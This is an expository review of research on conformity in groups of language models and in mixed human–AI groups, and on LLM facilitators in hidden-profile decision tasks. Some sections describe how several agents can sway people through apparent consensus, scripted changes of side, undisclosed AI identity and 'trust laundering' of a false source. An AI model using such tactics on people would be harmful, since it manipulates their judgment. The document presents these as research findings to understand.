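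These figures are not comparable with the earlier conformity rates, because several words could reasonably fill each blank, so a model that switches from one good adjective to another hasn't given up a correct answer. But many group decisions are choices between defensible options, such as which of two flats to rent. A frontier model that would never endorse an absurd choice may still yield to the majority on a close one, where its independent view would be most useful. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest that a few agents could lead a model far from its first answer through a series of plausible steps, though they did not test this.

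### What resistance costs

The model with the lowest conformity rate is not necessarily the best, because a model that never changes its answer scores 0% but also never corrects a wrong answer when the group is right. Hussain and Nielbo therefore use two measures. Resistance is the share of a model's correct answers that it keeps when all its peers give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the share of a model's wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers give the right answer.

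Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts meant to reduce conformity while still requiring an immediate answer. Every prompt that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. Reflection, which tells the model to re-check its answer against its own knowledge, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. They wrote another prompt specifically to avoid this trade-off, telling models to decide on the merits and to change their answer only for a reason they could name. It raised resistance by only 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. When resistance is plotted against receptivity, the results for the five prompts and the unprompted models fall close to a single downward-sloping line.

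This is probably because a model with no other evidence can't tell whether a confident group is right or wrong. Instructing the model to trust itself more will make it reject the group in both cases.

Whether Reflection improves accuracy depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly alone and has the average resistance (74.9%) and receptivity (59.6%) that Hussain and Nielbo measured on MMLU. Reflection preserves about 5.5 of its correct answers if the peers are always wrong, and prevents about 4.6 corrections if they are always right. These effects cancel out when the peers are right about 55% of the time, assuming they are equally likely to be right whether or not the model is. Peers as accurate as the model would usually be right more often than that when they all agree, so Reflection would lower the model's accuracy even as its conformity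 rate improved.

Step-by-step reasoning can avoid the trade-off because it gives the model evidence that doesn't come from the group. On mathematics and physical science subjects in MMLU, it raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. On subjects that depend mostly on memory, it made no clear difference to either. On GPQA, resistance rose 4.7 points but receptivity fell 10.0, probably because these models got only 37% of the questions right and so often reasoned their way to wrong answers. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the result, although an independent rater who applied their written rule agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects. Stronger models can work out more answers for themselves, so they may avoid the trade-off more often. But reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned, such as what another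 member saw at a site visit.

### Discussion against a vote

In a free discussion, the peers are live models that can also change their answers. Developers often use this method, called multi-agent debate, to improve accuracy. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. After a few rounds, they vote.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether debate improves on voting alone. They ran groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a plain vote on the agents' first answers 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. On simple arithmetic, a vote on the Qwen agents' first answers was right 99% of the time. After three rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers, this fell to 67%, which was worse than one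 agent alone. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few benchmarks, including one on professional medicine.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball to choose its answer. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it heard, plus one for its own.

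Suppose each of five agents starts with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. In that case, each agent adds one ball per answer, three right and two wrong, and has six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. If four agents happen to be right, everyone's chance rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. These cases balance out, so on average the debate doesn't make an agent any more accurate (mathematicians call such a process a martingale).

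Voting helps because independent errors partly cancel. If five agents answer independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. After one round of debate, the figure in this example drops to 67%, because all five have heard the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that agents only count answers and never recognize that one argument is better than another. Recognizing better arguments is the main reason people deliberate. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy barely changed across rounds, so the assumption seems to fit these small models on these questions. It may not fit stronger models, or tasks in which members hold different information.

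Choi and colleagues also changed how the agents updated their answers. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, the average for a two-round debate rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, nearly as high as the plain vote. This helped because the majority was usually right. In another version, the researchers locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. This raised the five-round average from 70.8% to 82.9%, partly because each agent got several chances to find the right answer. This method requires already knowing the answers, but the result suggests that agents in ordinary debates often reach a correct answer and then abandon it.

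Groups of people may be less sensitive to this problem. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared discussions among models and among people, and found that models' revised answers followed their peers' answers more closely than people's did. In the groups of models, a single switch to a worse majority answer could turn the group's gain from discussion into a loss.

### When discussion amplifies the majority

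Many questions that groups discuss have no correct answer, so researchers can't score the result for accuracy. They can still check for majority amplification, where the final result gives the initial majority more weight than its share of the group. Suppose seven agents split 4–3 in favour of a plan. If they vote immediately, the plan gets 57% support. If they talk first and one opponent switches, the vote is 5–2, or 71%. Under simple majority rule the plan passes either way, so someone who looked only at the outcome would miss the change. If the plan needed two-thirds support, it would pass only after the discussion.

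Discussion enlarges the majority when more agents join it than leave it. This is likely if agents treat a view's popularity as a reason to adopt it. It's less likely if the minority can offer evidence that the others can check.

The size of the meetings can also affect how far models move towards the majority. In *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026) gave six copies of a model fixed positions on a debate topic, each with a human-written argument. The copies met in small groups, read the arguments of everyone present and reported how much they supported the motion. The researchers then replaced some of the three-member meetings with five-member ones, without changing how often each pair met. Across 14 topics and six small open models, this moved support an average of 1.72 percentage points towards the side that most members of the larger meeting had started on. All six models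 moved in this direction, by 0.61 to 2.85 points. Changing who met whom in the three-member meetings also moved support, but not consistently towards either side.

Part of the reason may be the mix of opinions each member encounters. If five members split 3–2, a minority member in a three-member meeting has an even chance of meeting one person from each side. In a meeting of all five, that member always faces three opponents and has one ally. However, Gu and colleagues' simple models of pairwise influence explained only part of the shift.

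An effect of 1.72 points is small, and it comes from a single response to the arguments. Over several rounds, the effect could grow, or replies from the minority could reverse it. If it grows, splitting a large group of agents into smaller meetings would be an easy way to protect minority opinions.

### When the whole group moves

A group can also shift its judgment when there is no majority to follow. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas and asked them to rate how acceptable a harmful act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Some acts were personal, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, and others were impersonal, such as flipping a switch with the same result. Each model rated the dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself, which talked for six rounds and tried to reach a shared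 judgment. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

On personal dilemmas, the groups rated the harmful act as more acceptable than the same models did alone, with about 1.8 times the odds of giving a higher rating. Ratings on impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. All six models shifted, Gemma 3 the most and GPT-4.1 only in groups of three.

Human groups also become more willing to accept harm for a greater good, apparently because discussion makes them pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the reasons for this shift varied between AI models. For example, GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when that led to the best outcome, whereas groups of Llama 3.3 sometimes also became more favourable to actions with worse outcomes.

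Some of the shift may have come from longer reasoning or the push for consensus rather than from being in a group, because the groups exchanged arguments for six rounds and had instructions to seek agreement. Each group also contained only copies of one model, and a mixed group might behave differently. Even so, a developer who tested these models one at a time would have underestimated how readily a group of them accepts direct harm. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 in pairs would also have missed the change.

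## How people yield to AI voices in a group

People can also yield to AI. Someone who joins a chat with several agents may find that every agent disagrees with them, much as everyone else in the room disagreed with Asch's volunteers. If the agents run on the same model, they probably didn't reach their shared view independently, though it may seem that they did.

### Why several agents can amount to one witness

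Suppose a hiring committee adds three AI agents to its discussion, named Legal, Finance and Personnel, and all three prefer the same candidate. The committee may feel that three specialists have checked its choice, even if the software supplier gave one model three job titles. In that case, the agents share the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. The agents also read one another's messages, and models often adopt their peers' answers.

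Agreement among agents is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose three agents answer questions that each have two possible answers, and each agent is right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and all three are wrong on 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If they always give the same answer, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time, the same as for a single agent. If they share one answer on half the questions and err independently on the rest, a unanimous answer is right about 76% of the time, so most of the benefit of extra opinions is lost well before the agents become identical.

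Agents built on the same model can still add something if they have seen different evidence. If the Legal agent has read the candidate's current contract and the Finance agent has read the salary budget, their agreement means more than if both had read only the CV.

People often give agreement more weight than it deserves. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied AI advice that presented separate conclusions from different types of data. Participants treated agreement between these conclusions as evidence, even though it was unrelated to whether the AI was correct. The paper also cites earlier research in which people did this even after being told that only independent support should count.

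*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quiz teams with two AI helpers also took agreement between the models as a sign of reliability. When the models disagreed, teams switched answers less often (45% of the time), even if one model was right. When one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time. However, the AIs misled teams on only 1.7% of the questions that the teams had first answered correctly.

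In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on predictions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The advisers were simple statistical models, each 70% accurate, that often differed on individual cases. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. People relied too much on panels that mostly agreed, while a single dissenting adviser eased the pressure to conform. Agreement among these advisers was some evidence that they were right, because they didn't all make the same errors, but agreement among copies of one language model may be much weaker evidence.

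### One agent against several

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether the number of AI agents affects people's views when the arguments stay the same. They had 93 people talk with one, three or five agents about whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. The scripted arguments were the same for every group size, and agents in the larger groups took turns presenting them. Participants rated their views on a six-point scale before and after.

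Participants moved an average of 0.51 points towards the view of three agents who disagreed with them, but 0.16 points away from the view of a single agent who did. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five united opponents provoked reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom. But they did not measure reactance, and with about 30 people in each version, the study doesn't establish that five agents persuade less than three. The number of agents made a difference when the topic was video games, but not when it was self-driving cars.

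When the agents agreed with them, participants became more extreme, as people do in group polarisation. Their views moved 0.58 points further from neutral with five agents and 0.13 points with three. A single agent produced a shift of 0.25 points, which did not differ significantly from either.

Larger groups of agents increased normative influence, the pressure to fit in. In written answers, 3% of participants reported pressure to agree with one agent, 12% with three and 20% with five. One person compared the five agents to a high school clique. But participants with several agents did not report more informational influence, perhaps because they assumed all the agents drew on the same system. The script may also have added to the pressure, because the agents praised one another's points and a host agent pointed out that the others all agreed.

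Younger people were more susceptible. Among people who talked to three agents, someone ten years younger shifted their opinion on video games about 0.26 points further. Among those who talked to five, younger people felt more pressure on the topic of self-driving cars. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the others, which may explain some of its higher pressure ratings. Song and colleagues warn that less educated people are especially vulnerable to groups of agents, but their data don't support this, because less educated people felt more pressure only when they talked to a single agent.

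### United, divided and changing sides

Agents may disagree with one another or change sides during a discussion. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared these situations in a group chat between one person and three GPT-4o agents. Each of the 127 participants considered a value question, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, and a factual one, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, first alone and then after each of four rounds of messages.

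In the Majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the Minority condition, one opposed the participant and two agreed. The Diffusion condition began the same way, but one supporter switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

The table shows the average changes on factual questions over the four rounds, calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model.

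| Condition | Distance moved in either direction | Net movement towards the opposing side | Gain in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 31 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| Minority | 24 points | 13 points | 10 points |
| Diffusion | 18 points | 3 points | 20 points |

People facing a united majority moved the furthest. They had already moved significantly further than the Diffusion group after one round, and further than the Minority group from the third round on. But some people moved towards the agents and others moved away, so much of this movement cancelled out, and net movement did not differ reliably between the conditions. Neither did the share of people who switched sides at least once, which was 46% in Majority, 37% in Diffusion and 26% in Minority.

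The groups were also small enough for chance to matter. Minority and Diffusion were identical for the first two rounds, so any gap between them at that stage was due to chance or differences between the participants.

On value questions, people moved only about 11 points in every condition, and about one in ten switched sides. Lee and Lee propose that people treat agreement as a clue when a question has a right answer, but rely on their own values when it doesn't. This explanation seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that more agents did not increase informational influence. However, Song and colleagues used debatable social topics and asked people to report what had influenced them. Such reports can be very incomplete. In Lee and Lee's experiment, participants mostly denied giving in to pressure, and their answers did not differ by condition.

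Confidence rose by about 15 points on factual questions and 7 on value questions. A united majority did not reliably raise confidence more than the other conditions did. By the final round, confidence on factual questions had risen more in the Diffusion condition than in the Minority condition, which was the clearest difference. Watching agents change their minds one after another may feel like seeing evidence accumulate, even though the researchers had scripted the changes. But some participants found sudden switches confusing or suspicious.

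*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) found a similar effect with 480 people in Japan. One agent tried to persuade the participant to eat more healthily, and in most conditions a second agent, called Yuu, listened. When Yuu was sceptical at first but then was persuaded, participants changed their attitudes more, especially if they had chatted with Yuu beforehand. When Yuu remained unconvinced, participants changed less. An agent can therefore influence people by appearing to be persuaded, even if it doesn't argue for anything.

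### People who hardened their view

On factual questions, 17% of people facing a united majority moved consistently further in the direction of their original opinion, while 24% moved consistently towards the agents. The rest mostly went back and forth.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) analyses participants' comments further, and these comments suggest two reasons. Some people found the agents repetitive or unresponsive, suspected coordinated pressure and resisted it. Others checked the agents' claims and became more certain of their own answer. Only the first reaction is a backlash, and the second may be what a good discussion should produce. In the Minority condition, some participants dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously because it seemed independent.

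People can also harden their views because agents support them. On value questions, 42% of people in the Minority condition moved consistently further in their original direction, compared with 17% of those whom all three agents opposed.

Lee and Lee warn that these effects could lead to "trust laundering", in which one agent introduces a false source and other agents repeat it until users trust the claim from hearing it so often. They propose that chat software show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, which would help attentive users tell a second opinion from a repetition.

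Lee and Lee's results don't show whether the agents made people more accurate. The agents opposed participants whether they were right or wrong, so the movement scores combine people who gave up a correct answer with people who corrected a mistake. No comparison group answered repeatedly without agents, so some of the movement might have happened anyway. Each participant was the only human in the chat and spent less than half an hour there in total. A second person might have been an ally or added to the agents' majority. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) notes that researchers know very little about how people conform to agents in groups.

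### Mixed groups of people and agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put many people and many agents in the same group. Each group of 24 played 40 rounds of a description game. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure, made of triangles and other simple pieces. Each partner described the figure in one sentence, then saw the other's sentence. Both earned money based on how similar the two sentences were. Nobody supplied a vocabulary, so each group had to develop its own.

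Consensus here means the average similarity of the members' final descriptions. It was higher with a few agents, much lower when agents made up a third of the group, and high again when they made up three-quarters.

| Agents in the group | People in the group | Final consensus | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | none |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
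| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The groups with three and eighteen agents reached similar levels of consensus but agreed on very different descriptions. The group with three agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". In groups with eight or more agents, people moved towards the agents' original wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. The six people in the group with eighteen agents also agreed less with its final description than people in the group with three agents did with theirs, a difference that measuring consensus alone would not have shown.

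Two habits help explain how the agents gained influence. Adoption is how far a member's wording shifts towards a partner's, and persistence is how closely a member sticks to their own earlier wording. People adopted more than agents did in the first half of the game, and people's habits changed more over the game. The agents' first descriptions were also far more similar to one another than people's were, so a person who met a new agent each round kept encountering much the same wording, as if many partners had arrived at it independently.

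To test whether these habits mattered, Chen and colleagues changed the agents' instructions in groups with eight agents. They measured the ratio of the agents' influence on how the group thought about the figure to their influence on the group's wording. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, consensus barely changed, but the ratio fell by 43%. When they told the agents to keep their own wording, the ratio more than doubled and consensus fell by a further 9.6%.

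Chen and colleagues also traced where the words in each group's final vocabulary came from. They counted who used each of these words in the first three rounds after it appeared, then adjusted for the number of agents and people. A score of 50% means that the average agent and the average person contributed equally. When agents made up a third of the group, their score was 60.7%. For a word with that score, agents made about 44% of the early uses, well above their one-third share of the group.

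In this game, a weaker model influenced people less and disrupted consensus less. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agents' 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 7-billion-parameter version, consensus with eight agents rose from 0.534 to 0.725. They attribute this to the smaller model's inconsistent wording, which gave people no stable description to move towards, so they converged with one another instead. Both models are small by current standards, so it is unclear how a frontier model would behave.

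The study's main weakness is that its participant numbers are enough for only one group per condition. Similar groups can settle on different conventions by chance, and comparing members within single groups doesn't rule this out. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many agents a committee can safely include.

The game also differs from deliberation because members had no arguments to exchange and no conflicting interests, and the researchers paid them to agree. They lost nothing by adopting a partner's word for a shape, whereas a member of a housing co-operative who gives way in a dispute about roof repairs may have to live with a leak.

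### When people know that a member is an AI

Chen and colleagues told participants that a partner might be an AI, but not which partners were. After the game, they showed each person nine of their exchanges and asked whether the partner had been human and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was about 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when people thought the partner was an AI, after adjusting for features such as how similar the two descriptions were. In the group with eighteen agents this reluctance seemed to disappear, but that group had only six people. Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding agents' identities removes a natural protection. Their evidence is indirect, since people may have guessed that a partner was an AI because they disliked its description.

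Discounting AI messages can also hurt people. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), majority members dismissed messages from an AI as non-human, even when the AI was relaying a junior colleague's view.

Telling people that an agent is an AI doesn't remove its influence. Song and colleagues told participants they would be talking to AI agents, and three agents still moved opinions more than one agent did. Lee and Lee's participants also knew they were talking to AIs. None of these experiments randomly assigned who was told that a member was an AI, so they don't show how much disclosure reduces an agent's influence.

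People usually can't tell which members of a group chat are AIs unless they are told. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work in three-member text chats, some of which secretly included one or two AIs. Participants labelled 31.7% of the AIs as AI, but also 27.6% of the humans, which was no better than chance. Participants who knew more about AI were no more accurate.

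In a study by Yan and colleagues, participants' trust depended more on how an AI teammate behaved than on whether a teammate was an AI or a human. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in AI teammates at 5.22 and in human ones at 5.47. They rated their trust in AIs instructed to be supportive at 5.57, and in those instructed to disagree at 4.87. An undisclosed AI agent could therefore gain trust simply by agreeing with people. If each agent were labelled as an AI, people would at least know that it was one, but they still wouldn't know whether two agents that agree are running on the same model.

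## Helping a group share what its members know

The agents in these experiments swayed people by stating opinions. A facilitator can improve a decision without having an opinion of its own, by getting members to say what they know. This matters most when each member knows only a few of the important facts and nobody knows enough to see which option is best.

### The hidden profile task

In a hidden profile task, a group can find the best option only if its members share facts that each holds privately. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first such experiment in 1985, according to *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006). In that experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were split among the members. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective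 information processing* cites a later meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when they had to pool the facts themselves.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host an event like the Olympics. There were ten facts about each city. If each good fact counts as +1, each bad fact as −1 and each neutral fact as 0, Eldoron is clearly the best choice. But each member saw only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts, chosen so that Myloria looked best to everyone.

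| Facts available to | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of Green, Pink and Red | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Orange | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Blue | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The whole group | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Eldoron has seven advantages and one drawback, humidity. All five members knew about the humidity, but five of the advantages, such as easy public transport, were each known to only one member. Myloria has three drawbacks, and no member knew about more than one of them.

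If everyone voted immediately on the facts they had, Myloria would win 5–0. A vote can't correct an error that every member makes, so the group can find the right answer only by talking.

Talking often fails too. Any of the five members can bring up Myloria's nightlife, because they all know about it, but Eldoron's public transport will come up only if the one member who knows about it mentions it. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Some groups hardly discuss the facts at all. One group that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed compared preferences, found that everyone preferred the same candidate, and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts.

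A group may miss the best option even when its members share everything they know. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates and then had them read the record of a discussion in which all the facts came out. The readers still hardly ever found the best candidate. A facilitator may therefore have to get members to reconsider their first impressions as well as share their facts.

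Groups made up entirely of models have similar trouble. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden profile tasks. A single model with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time, but groups of models that each held some of the facts were right only 30.1% of the time. The models could use a fact once another model had stated it, but they rarely tried to find out what facts the others had, and larger groups did worse. On three of the tasks, people in human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion. The models are now fairly old, but the result suggests that adding AI members to a committee won't necessarily bring out facts that only some members know. Giving the models a simple structure for their communication led to much better results, and a facilitator can provide this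 kind of help.

### A message every 90 seconds

Alsobay and colleagues published the largest test of such a facilitator in October 2026. They recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups, which each had ten minutes to choose a city by text chat. They randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions: no help, a message at the start saying that people may have different information and should share it, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as the facilitator. The human facilitator was a sixth participant recruited in the same way as the others.

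Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any facts about the cities. Both had the same core instructions, which were to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and also replied when someone addressed it directly.

The fourth column of the table gives the share of groups in which Eldoron scored highest on the facts that members had mentioned.

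| Condition | Extra facts shared, compared with no help | Every member added a new fact | Eldoron ahead on the facts mentioned | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | none | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message at the start | 1.3 | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o facilitator | 2.9 | 61% | 63% | 23% |

GPT-4o increased the number of facts that groups shared, though members sent about as many messages in every condition. The effects of the human facilitators and the opening message were not statistically significant. The gain from GPT-4o seems to have come mainly from members who would otherwise have contributed nothing. The most forthcoming members shared no more than their counterparts in groups without help.

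But groups with GPT-4o did not make better decisions. Only 23% of them chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of groups without help, and the differences between the four conditions could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4o, calculated from these shares, runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The experiment can't show that GPT-4o did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

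The last two columns suggest that getting more facts into the discussion did not make the groups use them. In 63% of the groups with GPT-4o, members had mentioned enough facts to favor Eldoron over the other options, but far fewer groups chose it.

Members may have kept judging the cities by their first impression. Across all the groups, the odds of choosing Eldoron over Myloria were about 1.5 times as high for each extra point for Eldoron, and about 2.1 times as high for each point that Myloria lost. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a facilitator might achieve more by asking about the favourite's drawbacks than by collecting facts about every option equally.

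The scoring method also makes the groups look somewhat more mistaken than they were, because nobody told participants that all facts counted equally. A group could reasonably decide that Myloria's eager volunteers mattered more than Eldoron's breezes.

### A facilitator that waits for a reason to speak

An experiment by Córdova and colleagues had a better outcome. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and publications. Every member could see four of the attributes, plus two that no one else in the group could see. The instructions said that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see before the discussion.

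| Ratings available to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The whole group | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A is the right choice, and the first member's information already points to A. The other two members' information points to B and C.

The researchers' software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds to decide when to intervene. Whenever it found one, GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how helpful each of three types of message would be at that moment. A summary scored higher when members were discussing several attributes at once or repeating themselves. A nudge scored higher when someone had gone quiet. A devil's-advocate message, which argues for a rival candidate, scored higher when the group agreed quickly and nobody objected. All three scored lower if the facilitator had recently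 sent a message of the same type.

In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring message if its score was above 70; otherwise, the facilitator stayed silent. For example, suppose two members have just agreed on candidate B and the third has only written "ok". GPT-5 might score a summary at 45, a nudge at 65 and a devil's-advocate message at 85, and would then write only the devil's-advocate message. If someone posted while GPT-5 was writing, the software discarded the message and started again from the latest conversation.

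Some groups had no facilitator, some shared one that posted to everyone, and in the rest each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. The facilitators weren't given the candidates' ratings, but the shared facilitator's instructions listed which attributes each member had private information about, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. Facilitators of ordinary meetings rarely have such a list.

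Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did. The two kinds seemed to affect the discussion differently. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about candidate A, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Private facilitators did not clearly increase this number, but facts that everybody already knew were repeated about half as often in their groups, after adjusting for how much the groups discussed.

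### Better judgment or more agreement?

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A. A facilitator could therefore raise the score by helping members recognise the best candidate or by helping them agree on any candidate. Facilitated groups sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice, and their final votes were much more likely to be unanimous.

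If facilitators only promoted agreement, they should also have produced more unanimous wrong choices. Córdova and colleagues don't report how many there were, but the number can be calculated from their other results. Compared with no facilitator, the odds ratio for unanimity was 4.11 with private facilitators and 4.75 with a shared one. With 46 groups in each condition, these ratios and their confidence intervals match 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator, 37 with private facilitators and 38 with a shared one. For example, (37 ÷ 9) ÷ (23 ÷ 23) is 4.11. Subtracting the correct groups from these counts leaves the unanimous wrong ones.

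| Condition | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 (33%) | 8 (17%) | 23 (50%) |
| Private facilitators | 26 (57%) | 11 (24%) | 9 (20%) |
| Shared facilitator | 26 (57%) | 12 (26%) | 8 (17%) |

Unanimous wrong choices rose from 17% of groups without a facilitator to about 25% with one, although with so few groups this could be chance. Unanimous decisions were hardly more reliable with a facilitator. They were right 65% of the time without one, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one. If the facilitated groups had agreed just as often but been right only 65% of the time, 24 or 25 groups in each condition would have been correct, close to the actual 26. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from groups that agreed when they might otherwise have split.

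The additional agreement was still mostly on the right choice. With facilitators, 14 or 15 more groups were unanimous, and 11 more unanimously made the right choice. If the facilitators had pushed groups towards a candidate at random, only about a third of the additional unanimous choices would have been right.

How the split groups voted is unclear. If many of the 23 split groups without a facilitator already had two votes for candidate A, the facilitators may mostly have persuaded a third member, which would be a form of majority amplification. Under majority rule, the gain in accuracy would then be much smaller or might disappear. The individual votes would settle this.

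In another analysis with a similar result, Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group had seen enough ratings by the end of the discussion to know that A was ahead. At least two members had seen enough in 13 groups with private facilitators, compared with 18 groups without a facilitator. But where at most one member had seen enough, groups with private facilitators chose A unanimously 45% of the time (15 of 33), compared with 21% (6 of 28) without a facilitator. In 11 facilitated groups, nobody had seen enough, yet 6 of them chose A unanimously. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private facilitators helped members act correctly on limited knowledge, perhaps by repeating facts that members had discounted. Another possibility is that members became more willing to follow a colleague who happened to be right.

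Whether more agreement is good depends on the decision. A hiring committee that can't agree may lose all its candidates. But a split vote also shows everyone that the case is uncertain, which they could miss if the committee voted unanimously for the wrong person. Facilitation doesn't always increase agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities, and facilitation made no significant difference to consensus.

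### Why the two experiments had different results

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why only one of the experiments found better decisions. Córdova and colleagues' facilitators raised the share of correct decisions by 24 percentage points, well above the top of the rough range for GPT-4o, which is 6 points.

The members' starting positions are a likely reason. In Alsobay and colleagues' task, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong city. In Córdova and colleagues' task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, one of whom was right. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had already shown that starting positions strongly affected the decisions of 135 groups of three, which each chose an airline pilot from four candidates. When all three members began with the same wrong favourite, 7% of groups found the best candidate. When they began with different favourites that were all wrong,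 26% did. When they disagreed and one member already favoured the best candidate, 62% did. All 19 groups in which everyone had all the facts chose correctly.

Disagreement seems to help because it keeps people talking. In the pilot experiment, groups that disagreed at the start talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. A member who already favours the best candidate also helps by making sure the group considers it. Córdova and colleagues' facilitators therefore worked with groups that already disagreed and had a likely advocate for the right choice, whereas GPT-4o had to help groups discover a city that nobody had a reason to propose.

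Starting positions can't be the whole explanation, because they should also have made Córdova and colleagues' task easier for groups without a facilitator, but those groups were right 33% of the time, about the same as the 31% in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment. Stricter scoring probably hid some of the advantage, since Córdova and colleagues required three correct individual votes, while Alsobay and colleagues accepted whatever most members reported as the group's decision. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) used a very similar task in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, where groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. When each member initially preferred a different candidate, half of the groups chose correctly without a facilitator, according to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. A facilitator may thus have helped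 Córdova and colleagues' groups reach a level that some groups reach alone.

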